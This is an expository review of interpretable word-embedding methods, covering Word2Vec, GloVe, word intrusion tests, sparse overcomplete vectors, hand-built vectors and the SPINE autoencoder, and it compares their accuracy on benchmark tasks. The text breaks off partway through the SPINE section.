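# Interpretable word-embedding dimensions and downstream accuracy: sparse, rotated and antonym-based vectors compared with Word2Vec and GloVe

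## Word vectors, interpretable dimensions and how both are tested

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which other words appear near each word, so words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The best-known sets are Word2Vec, introduced by a group at Google in 2013, and GloVe, introduced at Stanford University in 2014. Both usually have 300 numbers per word. Other programs then use the vectors as input, for instance to sort news articles by topic or judge whether a film review is favourable.

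Each position in a word vector is a dimension, and in the original vectors almost none of the dimensions has a meaning a person can name. The word *mathematics* may have a high value in some dimension, but so will many unrelated words. Several research groups have tried to make the dimensions interpretable by setting most of the values to zero, rotating the axes, or replacing the axes with pairs of opposites such as hot and cold. These changes could make the vectors less useful, so testing them requires measuring both how interpretable the dimensions are and how useful the vectors remain. Most of the studies choose both measures from the same small set of tests.

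### How Word2Vec and GloVe learn their vectors

Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) observed in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that many language systems of the time treated each word as an index in a vocabulary, which doesn't show which words are similar in meaning. Their alternative, Word2Vec, has two versions. Skip-gram uses a word to predict the words around it, while continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) uses the surrounding words to predict the one in the middle.

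Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word $w$: $v_w$ for when it is the centre word and $v'_w$ for when it is a neighbour. The probability that word $c$ appears near word $w$ is then

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{u} \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

The dot in the exponent is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. Training gradually adjusts all the vectors until the neighbours that occur in the text get high probabilities.

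The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words, which makes the exact formula too slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with a shortcut, negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours the program draws $k$ random words $n_1, \ldots, n_k$ and maximises

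$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_w)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to push the dot product of real neighbours up and the dot products with random words down. With a large training text, two to five random words per pair are enough.

GloVe starts by counting. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first tabulated how often each word $j$ occurs in the context of each word $i$, a number they write $X_{ij}$. They argued that meaning shows up in ratios of these frequencies. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while *gas* is only 0.085 times as likely. *Water* goes with both and *fashion* with neither, and their ratios come out close to 1. GloVe then looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the logarithms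 of the counts, by minimising

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a word vector, $\tilde{w}_j$ is a context vector, and the two $b$ terms are constants specific to each word. The weight $f$ is small for rare pairs, whose counts are noisy, and stops growing at 100 co-occurrences.

Either way, related words end up close together. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives *school* and *university*, or *lake* and *river*, as examples. Directions in the space are also meaningful. When Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for *Madrid*, subtracted the one for *Spain* and added the one for *France*, the nearest word to the result was *Paris*.

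### Why one coordinate means nothing

Both objectives depend on the vectors only through their dot products. Rotating all the word and context vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the text equally well. Training therefore determines the relations between words but not the directions of the axes, which depend on the random starting values and other chance effects during training. Similarly, turning a map on a table doesn't change the distance between two towns, but it can change how far each town is from the table's left edge.

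Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, picked five dimensions of a skip-gram model at random and listed the words with the highest values on each. One list was *householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic*, and another was *money, toured, season, announced, banned*. A third, *score, two, best, three, four*, has some connection to numbers, but they report that only a few of the 300 dimensions are even that interpretable.

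Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) made the same complaint in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, using gender as an example. Nobody knows which dimension separates *man* from *woman*, or which values on it would stand for male and female. If such a dimension existed, it would also have nonzero values for *stochastic* and *bayesian*, which have nothing to do with gender.

A dimension is interpretable if the words with high (or low) values on it share a meaning that a person can name. For example, after Park and colleagues rotated the axes of their skip-gram model, the words with the highest values on one dimension were *paintings, portraits, painting, drawings* and *painter*. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, uses a much broader definition of interpretability that covers anything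 which presents a model in terms a human can understand.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, gave a practical reason for caring about the narrow sense. They accepted that the original vectors capture meaning, since a word's neighbours form sensible groups. But many classifiers attach a weight to each dimension, and the largest weights have the most influence on the prediction. Explaining the prediction therefore requires knowing what those dimensions stand for, which a word's neighbours do not show.

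### The geometry, in two dimensions

Four geometric terms recur throughout this literature, and vectors with only two numbers are enough to show each of them.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and researchers use it as a measure of how alike two words are:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

If two words have the vectors $a = (3,4)$ and $b = (4,3)$, the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the words count as very similar. Doubling $a$ to $(6,8)$ doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

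Orthogonal vectors are at right angles to each other. For example, $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$ have a dot product of −12 + 12 = 0, so their cosine is 0. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the whole space and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. Its matrix $T$ satisfies $T^{\top}T = I$.

A sparse vector is mostly zeros. For example, $(0,5)$ is sparser than $(3,4)$, though both have length 5. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of which are zero.

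The variance of a dimension measures how widely its values spread across the vocabulary. Suppose four words have the vectors $(-3, 0.9)$, $(-1, 1.1)$, $(1, 0.9)$ and $(3, 1.1)$. The first dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The second has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The words differ almost entirely in the first dimension, which is why researchers who can keep or inspect only some dimensions often start with the high-variance ones.

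### The word intrusion test

In the standard test of readability, people try to find a word planted in a list where it doesn't belong. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised the test in *Reading Tea Leaves*, before Word2Vec existed, for topic models, which are programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. Given *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people quickly pick *apple* because the other five are animals. Given *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, they can only guess. How often people find the planted word therefore measures how coherent the rest of the list is.

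Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues both used a five-word version for word vectors:

1. Choose a dimension and rank the whole vocabulary by its value on that dimension alone.
2. Take the four words at the top.
3. Draw an intruder from the lower half of the same ranking. It must also rank in the top 10% on at least one other dimension.
4. Shuffle the five words and have a person pick the one that does not belong.
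5. Repeat for many dimensions and several people, and report the share of correct picks.

Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time when there are five words, and about 17% of the time in Chang and colleagues' version, which has five top words and an intruder. The intruder must rank high on another dimension because otherwise people could reject a word simply for being rare. Faruqui and colleagues used the item *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, in which the intruder, *identity*, is not obvious.

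Scores for the untransformed vectors vary widely between studies. Faruqui and colleagues' three judges found the intruder 57% of the time, averaged over four kinds of embedding. Subramanian and colleagues ran a much larger crowdsourced test, with 5,400 answers and a majority vote of three workers per question. GloVe scored 23% and Word2Vec 26%, barely better than guessing. Part of the gap may come from the choice of dimensions, since Faruqui and colleagues showed their judges only the 25 with the highest variance in each embedding.

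The test covers only the few words at the top of a dimension and leaves out the thousands below them. A person can also spot an odd word out without being able to name what the others share, so a good score is strong evidence of coherence and somewhat weaker evidence of a nameable meaning.

### The distance ratio

Human judges are slow and cost money, and Park and colleagues wanted to compare 16 rotated sets of vectors with 300 dimensions each, or 4,800 dimensions in total, not counting the baselines. They instead used a slightly modified version of a test introduced by Sun and colleagues. This test keeps the top words and the intruder but uses distances between vectors in place of the human choice.

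For a dimension $a$ with top words $w_1, \ldots, w_k$, the average distance among the top words is

$$D^a_{\text{intra}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{dist}(w_i, w_j)}{k(k-1)}$$

and the average distance from the top words to the intruder is

$$D^a_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\sum_{i} \text{dist}(w_i, w_{\text{intruder}})}{k}$$

Distances are cosine distances, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. The score for the dimension is $D^a_{\text{inter}} / D^a_{\text{intra}}$, and the overall distance ratio is the average of these scores over all dimensions. If the top words lie 0.4 apart on average and the intruder lies 0.6 away from them, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from each other. Park and colleagues used five top words, repeated the calculation three times for each dimension, and measured ratios of 1.258 for the original skip-gram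 vectors and 1.095 for GloVe.

The distance ratio is easy to compute but somewhat circular, because its distances come from the vectors being tested. If an embedding wrongly places two unrelated words close together, a dimension with both among its top words scores better, though a human judge would not rate it higher. Ratios are also harder to compare when a transformation changes the distances themselves. A ratio of 1.3 for 3,000 sparse dimensions and the same ratio for 300 dense ones may not mean that people would find them equally readable.

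### The common tasks

To measure usefulness, Faruqui and colleagues put together a set of tasks that later studies mostly kept. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020), which builds dimensions from pairs of opposites, still used this set five years later and added a few tasks. Several of the later studies also include word analogy, which was not in the original set.

| Task | What the program must work out | Data |
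|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Stanford Sentiment Treebank: 6,920 training, 872 development and 1,821 test sentences |
| Question type | Which of six kinds of answer does a question call for (a person, a place, a number and so on)? | TREC: 5,452 training and 500 test questions |
| Sports news | Baseball or hockey? | 20 Newsgroups: 958 / 239 / 796 documents |
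| Computer news | IBM or Mac? | 20 Newsgroups: 929 / 239 / 777 documents |
| Religion news | Atheism or Christianity? | 20 Newsgroups: 870 / 209 / 717 documents |
| Noun phrase bracketing | Which two words of a three-word phrase belong together? | 2,227 phrases in ten parts |
| Word similarity | How alike are two words? | Lists of word pairs with human ratings, such as SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 |
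| Word analogy | What completes "a is to b as c is to …"? | 19,544 questions |

Researchers tune the classifier's settings on the development texts before using the test texts. For the sentiment task, the treebank includes negative sentences such as "we never feel anything for these characters" and positive ones such as "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy".

A classifier needs an input of fixed length, and sentences vary in length. All of these studies solve the problem by averaging. For a text with words $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, the input is

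$$x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{w_i}$$

so a two-word text with the vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,4)$ becomes $(1,2)$. Word order vanishes in the process: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same average. As a way of understanding sentences this is crude. As a way of testing word vectors it makes some sense, because the classifier has nothing to work with except what the vectors contain. Faruqui and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The later studies tried other standard classifiers, among them support vector machines and random forests, and tuned them on the development texts.

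In noun phrase bracketing, a program has to decide which words in a phrase form a unit. Correct answers include *(blood pressure) medicine*, where the first two words belong together, and *local (phone company)*, where the last two do. The phrases come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-annotated parse trees.

Researchers have given these phrases to the classifier in two ways. Faruqui et al. and Subramanian et al. join the three 300-number word vectors end to end into one vector of 900 numbers, which preserves word order. Park et al. and Mathew et al. average the three vectors into one of 300 numbers, which discards word order, so the classifier has to predict the grouping from the kinds of words in the phrase. Bracketing scores for joined and averaged vectors are therefore results on two different problems.

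Word similarity involves no classifier at all. The researcher computes the cosine similarity of each pair of words, ranks the pairs by it, and compares the ranking with one based on human ratings. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs; the formula assumes no ties. With three pairs, if the vectors rank the most similar pair first but swap the other two, $\rho$ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The score also depends on the word list. SimLex-999, which contains 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, is designed to measure strict similarity rather than relatedness. For example, *doctor* and *hospital* are related but not similar.

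Of the analogy questions, 8,869 are about meaning, mostly people and places (Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?), and 10,675 are about grammar (*dance* is to *dancing* as *fly* is to what?). The usual way to answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?" is to compute $v_b - v_a + v_c$ and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result, excluding the three words in the question. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected word.

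Park and colleagues point out that an orthogonal transformation cannot change similarity and analogy scores, because these depend only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. Any loss of accuracy from methods that use such transformations can therefore appear only in the classification tasks.

### What a trade-off would look like

To test whether making vectors more readable lowers accuracy, a researcher can transform one set of original vectors into several versions, each more readable than the last by the intrusion test. The researcher then trains the same classifier on the same texts for every version, with the same tuning, and scores them all on the same test texts. If accuracy falls as the intrusion score rises, the slope shows how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in readability. If accuracy stays level, nothing is lost. Changing the classifier or the data between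 versions spoils the comparison. Changing the length of the vectors can also spoil it, though less obviously. A classifier that receives 3,000 numbers per text instead of 300 has ten times as many weights to fit, and a gain in accuracy may come from the extra weights rather than from readable dimensions.

There are decent reasons to expect interpretable dimensions to lower downstream accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues point to the extreme case of one-hot vectors, in which every word has its own dimension, with a 1 there and zeros everywhere else. These dimensions are perfectly interpretable, but any two different words are orthogonal, like $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so what a classifier learns about *superb* does not carry over to *excellent*. In experiments on topic models by Chang and colleagues, the model that generally predicted unseen text best was also the one whose topics did worst with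 human judges. Topic models work differently from word vectors, so this result is at most weak evidence of a similar trade-off in word vectors.

Subramanian and colleagues themselves make an argument for the opposite outcome. A dimension that stands for place names is a ready-made feature, and a classifier may find good weights more easily with such features. Mathew and colleagues aimed only to add readable dimensions while maintaining performance.

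Small gains or losses in accuracy will be hard to detect with these tests. The TREC test set has 500 questions, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the sampling of questions gives each score a standard error of about one point, so a half-point loss on that task would look much the same as no loss.

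## Sparse coding of Word2Vec and GloVe vectors

Before Word2Vec appeared, researchers were already making word vectors sparse so that people could read them. In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell published non-negative sparse embeddings (NNSE), in which most values are zero and none is negative. They started from a table of which words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the usual way to compress such a table, gives a few hundred dense dimensions that are hard to read. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a review of this research, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues report that people found the intruder 46% of the time with 300 SVD dimensions and 92% with NNSE. The two kinds of vector did about equally well at predicting people's behaviour in experiments and their brain activity in a scanner,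 though neither of those tests involved classifying texts.

Murphy and colleagues built their vectors from scratch, whereas Faruqui and colleagues wanted a method that would make any finished set of vectors sparse, including Word2Vec and GloVe. They called the results sparse overcomplete word vectors, which later papers shorten to SPOWV. "Overcomplete" means the new vectors have more dimensions than the old ones.

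### From 300 numbers to 3,000

Sparse coding rebuilds each original vector as a weighted sum of vectors from a shared list, the dictionary. Let $x_i$ be the original vector of word $i$, with 300 numbers. The dictionary $D$ has 3,000 columns, each of which is also a vector of 300 numbers. The code $a_i$ holds 3,000 weights, one per column, and this code is the new word vector. For a vocabulary of $V$ words, the program looks for the dictionary and the codes that minimise

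$$\sum_{i=1}^{V} \left( \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1 \right) + \tau \lVert D \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its rebuilt version. Without it, the best code for every word would be all zeros.

The second term, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It can make weights exactly zero. For example, with a single number $x$ and a single weight $a$, the program minimises $(x-a)^2 + \lambda|a|$. If $\lambda = 1$ and $x = 2$, the best $a$ is 1.5. If $x = 0.3$, the best $a$ is exactly 0, because any step away from zero adds more penalty than it saves in error. A squared penalty, with $a^2$ in place of $|a|$, would give 1 and 0.15, which are smaller than the original numbers but not zero.

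The third term, an L2 penalty on the dictionary, prevents the dictionary vectors from growing without limit. Doubling every dictionary vector and halving every code leaves the rebuilt vectors unchanged but halves the L1 penalty, so without the third term the program could repeat this indefinitely. Faruqui and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.00001, which kept the dictionary vectors close to length 1.

A large dictionary makes sparse codes possible. For example, if a dictionary contains only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the code for the word vector $(3,4)$ must be $(3,4)$, which has no zeros and an L1 sum of 7. If the dictionary also contains $(0.6, 0.8)$, the code becomes $(0,0,5)$, because 5 times that vector is exactly $(3,4)$. This code has two zeros and an L1 sum of 5, so its penalty is lower. With 3,000 dictionary vectors in a 300-dimensional space, many words will have a few dictionary vectors that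 point in roughly the same direction as their own vectors.

Ordinary gradient descent rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. Faruqui and colleagues therefore used a variant that tracks the running average of each weight's gradient and sets the weight to zero whenever that average is no larger than $\lambda$. They tried three values of $\lambda$ and two code lengths, 10 and 20 times the original. Among the combinations that left at least 90% of the values at zero, they kept the one that scored best on the WordSim-353 similarity list. The chosen GloVe and skip-gram vectors both had 3,000 dimensions, with 91% zeros for GloVe and 92% for skip-gram.

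The vectors are less simple than these percentages suggest. Nine percent of 3,000 is 270, so a sparse GloVe vector has nearly as many nonzero values as the original had numbers. A person may be able to interpret a single dimension, but reading a word's whole vector would still mean going through a couple of hundred entries.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper on finding interpretable features inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, cites early work on embeddings as one of the foundations of its method. It uses the broader term "dictionary learning" for this family of techniques.

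### Non-negative and binary versions

The basic method allows negative weights, so a dimension can have one group of words at its top and an unrelated group at its bottom, and a reader has to make sense of both. The non-negative version requires every weight in the codes to be zero or more, so the program can build word vectors only by adding dictionary vectors. During training, it replaces any negative weight with zero.

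The binary version allows only 0 and 1, so a word either belongs to a dimension or doesn't. Finding the best binary codes directly is intractable because a vocabulary of 100,000 words with 1,000 dimensions gives 100 million yes-or-no choices that depend on one another. Faruqui and colleagues instead computed the non-negative codes and changed every nonzero value to 1.

Each binary dimension is a list of words. Among the randomly picked lists printed for GloVe, one begins *dress, shirt, ivory, shirts, pants* and another consists of years from 1968 to 1977. A third, *hot, fresh, fish, 1/2, wine, salt*, seems to come from recipes. A person can guess a list's theme but might struggle to say exactly which words belong.

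### Accuracy before and after

Faruqui and colleagues compared the original vectors with the basic sparse version and the binary version on seven tests. The SimLex-999 scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GloVe | GloVe, sparse | GloVe, binary | Skip-gram | Skip-gram, sparse | Skip-gram, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 36.9 | 38.9 | 39.7 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
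| Sentiment | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| Question type | 76.2 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Sports news | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 98.2 | 95.2 |
| Computer news | 79.7 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| Religion news | 86.7 | 88.8 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| Noun phrase bracketing | 77.9 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Average, as published | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |

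The published average for the original GloVe vectors seems to be a mistake. The seven scores average 75.9, which would make the gain from sparse coding about 3.6 points instead of 3.2.

Sparse vectors beat the originals on every classification task. The GloVe gain of 4.4 points on bracketing is too large to attribute to chance, since about 2,000 test phrases give each score a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. The skip-gram gain of 1.5 points is less certain, and some later retests did not reproduce the improvement on this task.

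SimLex-999 is the exception. Skip-gram lost 1.9 points there, while GloVe gained 2.0. The study's two shorter sets of vectors, with 50 and 48 numbers per word, gained 2.3 points and lost 0.6 respectively. The average change across all four sets is less than half a point. This is suspicious, because word similarity is the only test in the table that involves no trained classifier. Faruqui and colleagues also chose their settings using a similarity list, which should have favoured the sparse vectors on this test more than on any other.

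The two sets of shorter vectors gained the most from sparse coding, with average accuracy rising by 5.3 and 6.7 points. On question type, the accuracy of the 48-number vectors rose from 63.8% to 79.2%. A classifier with only 48 inputs per text has very few weights, and sparse coding raised the number of inputs to 960.

Faruqui and colleagues also varied the code length for GloVe, trying 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 times the original 300 numbers. The average score rose with each increase up to ten times (the 3,000 in the table), then began to fall.

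They also tried two ways of simplifying the vectors without lengthening them. One replaced positive values with 1 and all others with 0. The other, from *Revisiting Embedding Features for Simple Semi-supervised Learning* (Guo, Che and colleagues, 2014), replaced values above the average positive value with 1, values below the average negative value with −1, and all others with 0. Averaged over the four sets of vectors, both simplified versions scored lower (69.0 and 69.8) than the originals (71.0), while the long sparse codes scored 75.2. This comparison isn't entirely fair to short vectors, because rounding to two or three values discards detail that sparse coding is meant to preserve. Guo and colleagues had got better results from their rule than from dense vectors when finding names of people and places in text, but they gave the classifier the high and low values as separate features,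 which doubled the number of dimensions.

### The intrusion scores

The judges' score on the word intrusion test rose from 57% with the original vectors to 71% with the sparse ones, and agreement between the judges rose from 70% to 77%. The paper's text calls the first two figures agreement, but its table lists them as accuracy, and Klindt and colleagues also read them that way.

All three judges did better with the sparse vectors, scoring 71, 70 and 72%, compared with 61, 53 and 56% for the original vectors. The test used only 100 questions for each kind of vector, so the true gain could easily be several points larger or smaller than 14. It also pooled all four sets of vectors, so GloVe and skip-gram have no separate readability scores to compare with their accuracy.

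A bigger worry is that the judges saw only the 25 highest-variance dimensions of each set. For GloVe, that was 25 of the 300 original dimensions but only 25 of the 3,000 sparse ones. The remaining sparse dimensions could have been much harder to interpret, but a later test suggests they weren't. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) applied the same sparse coding to FastText, another set of 300-dimensional word vectors, and picked the dimensions at random. People found the intruder 31% of the time with the original vectors and 77% with the sparse ones.

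### Why a linear classifier likes long sparse vectors

Sparse coding computes each code from the original vectors alone, with no new text, so any gain in accuracy must come from putting the same information in a form that the classifier can use better.

The classifier in these experiments was a logistic regression on the average of a text's word vectors, so the score for a text of $n$ words is

$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta \cdot v_{w_i}$$

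where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. In effect the classifier gives every word a score and averages the scores. With the original vectors, 300 weights have to produce suitable scores for the whole vocabulary.

A single weight per dimension sometimes cannot pick out the words a task needs. Suppose that words about temperature lie along one dimension, with cold words at −1, mild words at 0 and hot words at 1, and that the task is to find texts about mild weather. For any weight, the score rises steadily from cold to hot, falls steadily or stays flat, so mild words can never score higher than both of the other groups. Giving each group its own dimension, with $(1,0,0)$ for cold, $(0,1,0)$ for mild and $(0,0,1)$ for hot, solves the problem. A weight of 1 on the second dimension and 0 on the others then picks out the mild words, although the new vectors contain the same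 information as the single number.

Longer vectors alone would not achieve this. If each code were a fixed matrix $M$ times the original vector, then $\theta \cdot Mx = (M^{\top}\theta) \cdot x$, and a classifier could reach the same scores by using the weights $M^{\top}\theta$ on the original vectors. In sparse coding, however, the L1 penalty sets small weights to zero, which makes the code a nonlinear function of the original vector. With one-hot vectors, the extreme case, the classifier could give each word in its training texts any score.

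Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) argued in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that sparse representations are easier to separate linearly because they spread information over many dimensions. They also warned that too much sparsity can hurt accuracy for a given number of dimensions.

An experiment from before SPOWV shows that the benefit of sparse vectors can depend on the classifier. In *Compound Embedding Features for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers to decide whether a word is part of a name. They sorted the vocabulary into 500 clusters and again into 2,500 clusters, then represented each word by the two clusters it belonged to. This gives a vector of 3,000 values, only two of them nonzero. A linear classifier's accuracy rose from 94.38% with the dense vectors to 96.10% with the clusters. The accuracy of a small neural network, which can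 learn nonlinear boundaries itself, fell from 96.87% to 96.02%. Clustering had discarded some information, and only for the linear classifier did the benefit outweigh that loss.

Templeton's *Word Equations* builds sparse codes from a dictionary of 3,000 actual word vectors and 11 directions for grammatical properties such as being a noun, so every dimension has a name. The code for *carbon* includes 0.79 times *nitrogen* and 0.3 times *fossil*. Templeton trained a logistic regression on the original FastText vectors, on the sparse codes, and on the 300-number vectors rebuilt from those codes. On question type, they scored 84.2%, 86.2% and 81.4% respectively. The rebuilt vectors contain only information from the codes, yet the codes scored almost five points higher. The order was the same on film reviews, at 85.35% for the originals, 87.51% for the codes and 85.08% for the rebuilt vectors.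 Vectors made by Faruqui and colleagues' method scored 84.4% on question type, one more correct answer out of 500 than the originals.

These results don't separate the effect of the codes' length from that of their readability, since the rebuilt vectors are both shorter and harder to read. Subramanian and colleagues credit such gains to readability, but readable axes can't be the cause for the classifier that Faruqui and colleagues used. Their logistic regression also penalised the squared length of the weight vector $\theta$. If all the 3,000-number codes are rotated by a random orthogonal matrix $T$, the dimensions become meaningless mixtures. But the weights $T\theta$ give every text the same score as before, because $T\theta \cdot Ta = \theta \cdot a$, where $a$ is the text's vector. They also have the same length as $\theta$, and so the same penalty. The fully trained classifier would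 therefore make exactly the same predictions with unreadable dimensions.

The gain must therefore come from the words' relative positions in the higher-dimensional space. Sparse coding changes these positions and makes the axes readable at the same time, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Work on images suggests that the dictionary may not need to be especially meaningful. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, found that randomly chosen training examples made as good a dictionary as a carefully learned one, and that how the codes were computed mattered more.

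Faruqui and colleagues showed that an interpretable version of GloVe or skip-gram vectors can match or beat the accuracy of the originals when the classifier is linear. Their results do not show that interpretability itself improves accuracy, or that vectors limited to 300 dimensions could be made interpretable without losing accuracy.

### Vectors with a known meaning in every dimension

With sparse coding, a person still has to look at the top words of a dimension and guess what they share. Faruqui and Dyer (2015) avoided this guessing in *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations* by building vectors from databases that linguists and crowdworkers had compiled by hand. Each dimension is 1 if a particular fact is true of the word and 0 if it is not. *Blood* has a 1 for the colour red, *lioness* has a 1 for animal, and *cannibal* has a 1 for disgust, for fear and for negative sentiment.

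The result has 172,418 dimensions and covers 119,257 words. Nearly all the dimensions come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and from old dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms. The rest cover emotions, connotations, colours, parts of speech and the kinds of situation that a word evokes. An average word has a 1 in only 34 dimensions, so a person can read its whole vector.

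Faruqui and Dyer compared these hand-built vectors with the GloVe and skip-gram vectors used in the SPOWV study. They also used SVD to reduce the hand-built vectors to 300 dense dimensions.

| Vectors | Numbers per word | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | Sentiment | Noun phrase bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 300 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| GloVe | 300 | 60.5 | 36.9 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
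| Hand-built | 172,418 | 44.6 | 56.6 | 79.4 | 83.3 |
| Hand-built, squeezed | 300 | 45.4 | 57.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Skip-gram and hand-built joined | 172,718 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

The hand-built vectors scored 83.3% on bracketing, higher than the original GloVe and skip-gram vectors and all their sparse versions. On sentiment they scored 79.4%, between GloVe and skip-gram, which is a little disappointing given that they include lists of positive and negative words. The similarity scores depend heavily on the test set. A database of synonyms is well suited to SimLex-999, which tests strict similarity, but much less suited to WordSim-353, which also gives high ratings to words that are only related.

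These vectors contain different information from Word2Vec and GloVe, so the comparison cannot isolate how interpretable dimensions affect accuracy. Some of that information may be particularly helpful for bracketing, since the part-of-speech labels come from the Penn Treebank, as do the test phrases.

Compressing the vectors based on hand-built knowledge from 172,418 dimensions to 300 lowered their scores by 7.1 points on bracketing and 4.0 on sentiment, while their SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 scores rose slightly. Their score on a third similarity list fell from 77.8 to 67.0, but that list has only 65 word pairs. As with SPOWV, length mattered most on tasks that required training a classifier. The 300-dimension vectors did worse than both GloVe and skip-gram on both classification tasks, and compression had also made their dimensions uninterpretable.

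## Sparse vectors from an autoencoder and from a topic model

Faruqui and colleagues chose the settings for their sparse vectors by a word similarity score and checked interpretability afterwards. For SPINE (sparse interpretable neural embeddings), Subramanian and colleagues instead looked for the settings that gave the most coherent dimensions, and found that those settings made the vectors less useful.

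### How SPINE computes a word's vector

SPINE is an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. A GloVe or Word2Vec vector of 300 numbers goes in, passes through a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and comes out as 300 numbers again. The values of the 1,000 hidden units are the new word vector. For a word with the original vector $x$, the two steps are

$$z = f(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \tilde{x} = zW_o + b_o$$

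where $z$ is the new vector, $\tilde{x}$ is the rebuilt one, and the network learns the matrices $W_e$ and $W_o$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_o$. The 1,000 rows of $W_o$ do the job of the dictionary in sparse coding, since the network rebuilds every word as a weighted sum of them. But sparse coding searches for each word's weights separately, while SPINE calculates them from the original vector in one step.

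The function $f$ sets negative values to 0 and caps everything else at 1:

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le 0 \\ t & 0 < t < 1 \\ 1 & t \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

If a unit's constant in $b_e$ is −0.4 and a word's weighted sum $xW_e$ for that unit is 1.9, the total is 1.5, which is capped at 1. A sum of 0.7 gives 0.3, and a sum of 0.2 gives −0.2, which is raised to exactly 0. A reader can therefore treat each value as a degree of membership from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("fully").

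SPINE is a "denoising" autoencoder, meaning that it adds random noise to its input vectors during training. The noise made the resulting vectors 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error. Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to the internal activations of large language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists SPINE among the forerunners of that work.

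### Why a low average does not make a vector sparse

Training minimises the sum of three terms. One is the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, as in sparse coding. The other two replace the L1 penalty.

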